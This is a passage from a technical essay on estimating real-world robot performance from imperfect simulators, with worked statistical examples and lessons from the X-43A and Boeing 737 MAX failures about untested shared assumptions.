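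*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one such correction, a rule for comparing two robot policies that stops the trials early if one policy is clearly better and continues them if the two are close. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential rules needed far fewer trials than series of fixed length, and fewer still when each trial was scored with partial credit instead of only pass or fail.

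### Adding a few real trials to many simulated ones

Simulated runs can make the estimate from a few real trials more precise. In a *matched trial*, the team runs the same policy from the same starting conditions in the simulator and in reality. It then computes

corrected estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the matched trials

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It is a close relative of the control variate.

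Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 20 matched trials, it succeeds 18 times in the simulator and 14 times in reality, and every trial that succeeds in reality also succeeds in the simulator. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the real result minus the simulated result is 0 in 16 trials and −1 in the other four. The average difference is −0.20, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 90% − 20% = 70%.

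The differences have a variance of 0.20 − 0.20² = 0.16, and the simulated runs have a variance of 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is therefore

√(0.16/20 + 0.09/1,000) = 0.090

or 9.0 percentage points. The 20 real trials alone also give 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 · 0.3/20), or 10.2 points. It would take 26 real trials without a simulator to reach 9.0 points, so the simulated runs are worth only six real ones.

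The gain is small because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the four disagreements in 20 trials. Even a million simulated runs would reduce the standard error only to 8.9 points. A better simulator would help much more. If the plan succeeded in 75% of the 1,000 simulated runs and in 15 of the 20 simulations matched to real trials, with only one simulated outcome differing from the real one, the standard error would be 5.1 points, about as good as 82 real trials.

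The correction can also change the estimate itself. If the simulated robot had succeeded in all 20 matched trials, the conditions in those trials would appear easier than average, and the corrected estimate would be 90% − 30% = 60%.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a robot arm that picks up objects. They took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. They also tested π0, a general-purpose policy they had trained further on seven objects. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version that gives the simulator less weight when it predicts real results poorly. They applied it to a self-driving car and a four-legged robot.

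| What the trials measured | Matched trials | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, tomato policy | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials |
| Arm, π0, three of those positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Car, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | above 0.9 | 83% less variance |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |

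With the fourth starting position left out, π0 did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The gaps between real and simulated scores then varied more than the real scores, so the correction added noise. The car's simulator did much better, but it reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives, which is easier than predicting a drive that nobody has made.

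The savings for the arm are also below the control-variate formula's limits of 52% for a correlation of 0.72 and 35% for 0.59, presumably because Badithela and colleagues gave the simulator full weight and used cautious confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

Estimating the best weight from the matched trials does not always help. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that when scores follow a bell curve, doing so beats using the real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where *n* is the number of matched trials. For 20 trials, the threshold is 0.24. They also found that the confidence interval tends to be too narrow if the same trials supply both the weight and the average.

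### Limits of the correction

The correction assumes that the matched trials are a random sample of the conditions in the simulated runs, which trials aimed at a suspected error are not. If half the matched trials take place on carpet but only 5% of the simulated floors are carpeted, the corrected estimate will be wrong. The team therefore needs two sets of real trials, one aimed at the common assumptions and one chosen at random for the estimate. Badithela and colleagues met the random-sampling assumption only approximately, because most of their simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones.

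The matched trials should also use the plan itself. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that exploits the simulator's errors.

Twenty trials are very few, even with a simulator. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 88%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that measuring a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 real trials in the worst case. Average performance is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates average performance and that safety testing has to cover extreme cases separately.

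### After a false pass

When a plan passes the check but fails in reality, the team should first rerun it in the simulator under the conditions measured during the trial. If the simulated robot also falls, the simulator was adequate and the team had tested the plan under the wrong conditions. If it still walks, the simulator is wrong, and the recordings from the trial should show where the real and simulated robots begin to move differently. The team then adds the false assumption to its list and looks for others with the same origin, such as other numbers from the same drawing.

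The failure also changes the estimate of how much the check overstates results. Suppose nine earlier plans scored an average of 2 points lower in reality than in the check, and the new plan scored 30 points lower. The average gap over all ten is 4.8 points, which is too large for ordinary plans and far too small for plans like the failed one. A Gaussian process avoids this by applying most of the change to similar plans. If a plan's gap has a correlation of 0.5 with the failed plan's gap, its predicted gap is 2 + 0.5 · 28 = 16 points. For a very different plan, the prediction stays near 2.

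A false pass may have several causes, and an investigation that stops at the first error could leave others in the models for the next trial. The X-43A, an uncrewed NASA research aircraft, was lost in June 2001 when the rocket carrying it to its test speed went out of control. According to NASA (2003), no single factor caused the loss, but errors in several models had made the control system's margins look larger than they were. Aviation Week's *X-43A crash had several causes, report says* lists mistakes in modelling the fins' actuators, the aerodynamics and other parameters. SpaceNews' *The board studying the June 2 loss of the first X-43A mission* describes how investigators worked through a fault tree with more than 600 elements and ran new wind-tunnel tests.

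Plans that passed earlier need review because they may depend on the same false assumption without having met the conditions that expose it. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to such a review. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates the nose is too high. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that Boeing's hazard analysis assumed pilots would quickly recognize and counteract an unintended activation.

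Boeing used a flight simulator to test its assumption about how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation. The tests moved the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controls, as the software would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the activation. In the accidents, that fault also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to deal with all of this at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The hazard analysis and the simulator tests had both left out the effect of the combined alerts, so their agreement was not evidence of how pilots would respond to those alerts.

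On the flight just before the first crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but their responses also differed from the assumption. A team should therefore treat a trial that succeeds for an unexpected reason as evidence against the check.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models. The NTSB recommended that, for every other type of US-certified transport aircraft, manufacturers recheck the safety assessments that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly. It also wanted regulators abroad to know about the problem. A team that has already passed many plans can likewise start by rechecking those that depend most on the false assumption and would do the most harm.

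### When no safe trial exists

Some plans can't be tried on a small scale or undone if they fail. For these plans, the other evidence comes from tests of individual parts, physical mockups, records of similar plans, and simulations with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Each can reveal some errors that the simulators share, but none shows how the complete plan behaves in reality.

People disagree about whether this is enough. US aviation rules accept analysis, tests or both, and the guidance in force at the time allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly. Boeing said its assumptions followed this guidance. The NTSB considered the guidance inadequate and called for validated methods to test such assumptions and for designs that limit the consequences of human error. Badithela and colleagues argue that simulations alone cannot support rigorous statistical conclusions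 about real performance. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, would accept a proof about a model that includes a cautious allowance for its own errors.

A simulator could have reproduced the missing alerts in the 737 MAX case, so the case does not show that simulator evidence can never be enough. But it suggests that a team without a safe trial has to look especially hard for untested common assumptions. Large margins also help. On the Space Shuttle's first re-entry, the body flap had to move twice as far as predicted, but it had room to move nearly three times the predicted distance. Engineers can justify such a margin if they know roughly how wrong their models have been about similar machines. They have no such record for an entirely new kind of plan, so they have to choose a margin by judging how much risk is acceptable.

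A plan with a lower score may then be the better choice if it allows a safe trial. Suppose plan A is worth 90 points if it works and plan B is worth 80, each has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption, and failure in full use loses 1,000 points. Without a trial, plan A is worth 0.9 · 90 − 0.1 · 1,000 = −19 points on average. If a trial that subtracts 5 points would reliably reveal a false assumption in plan B, plan B is worth 0.9 · 80 − 5 = 67 points on average.
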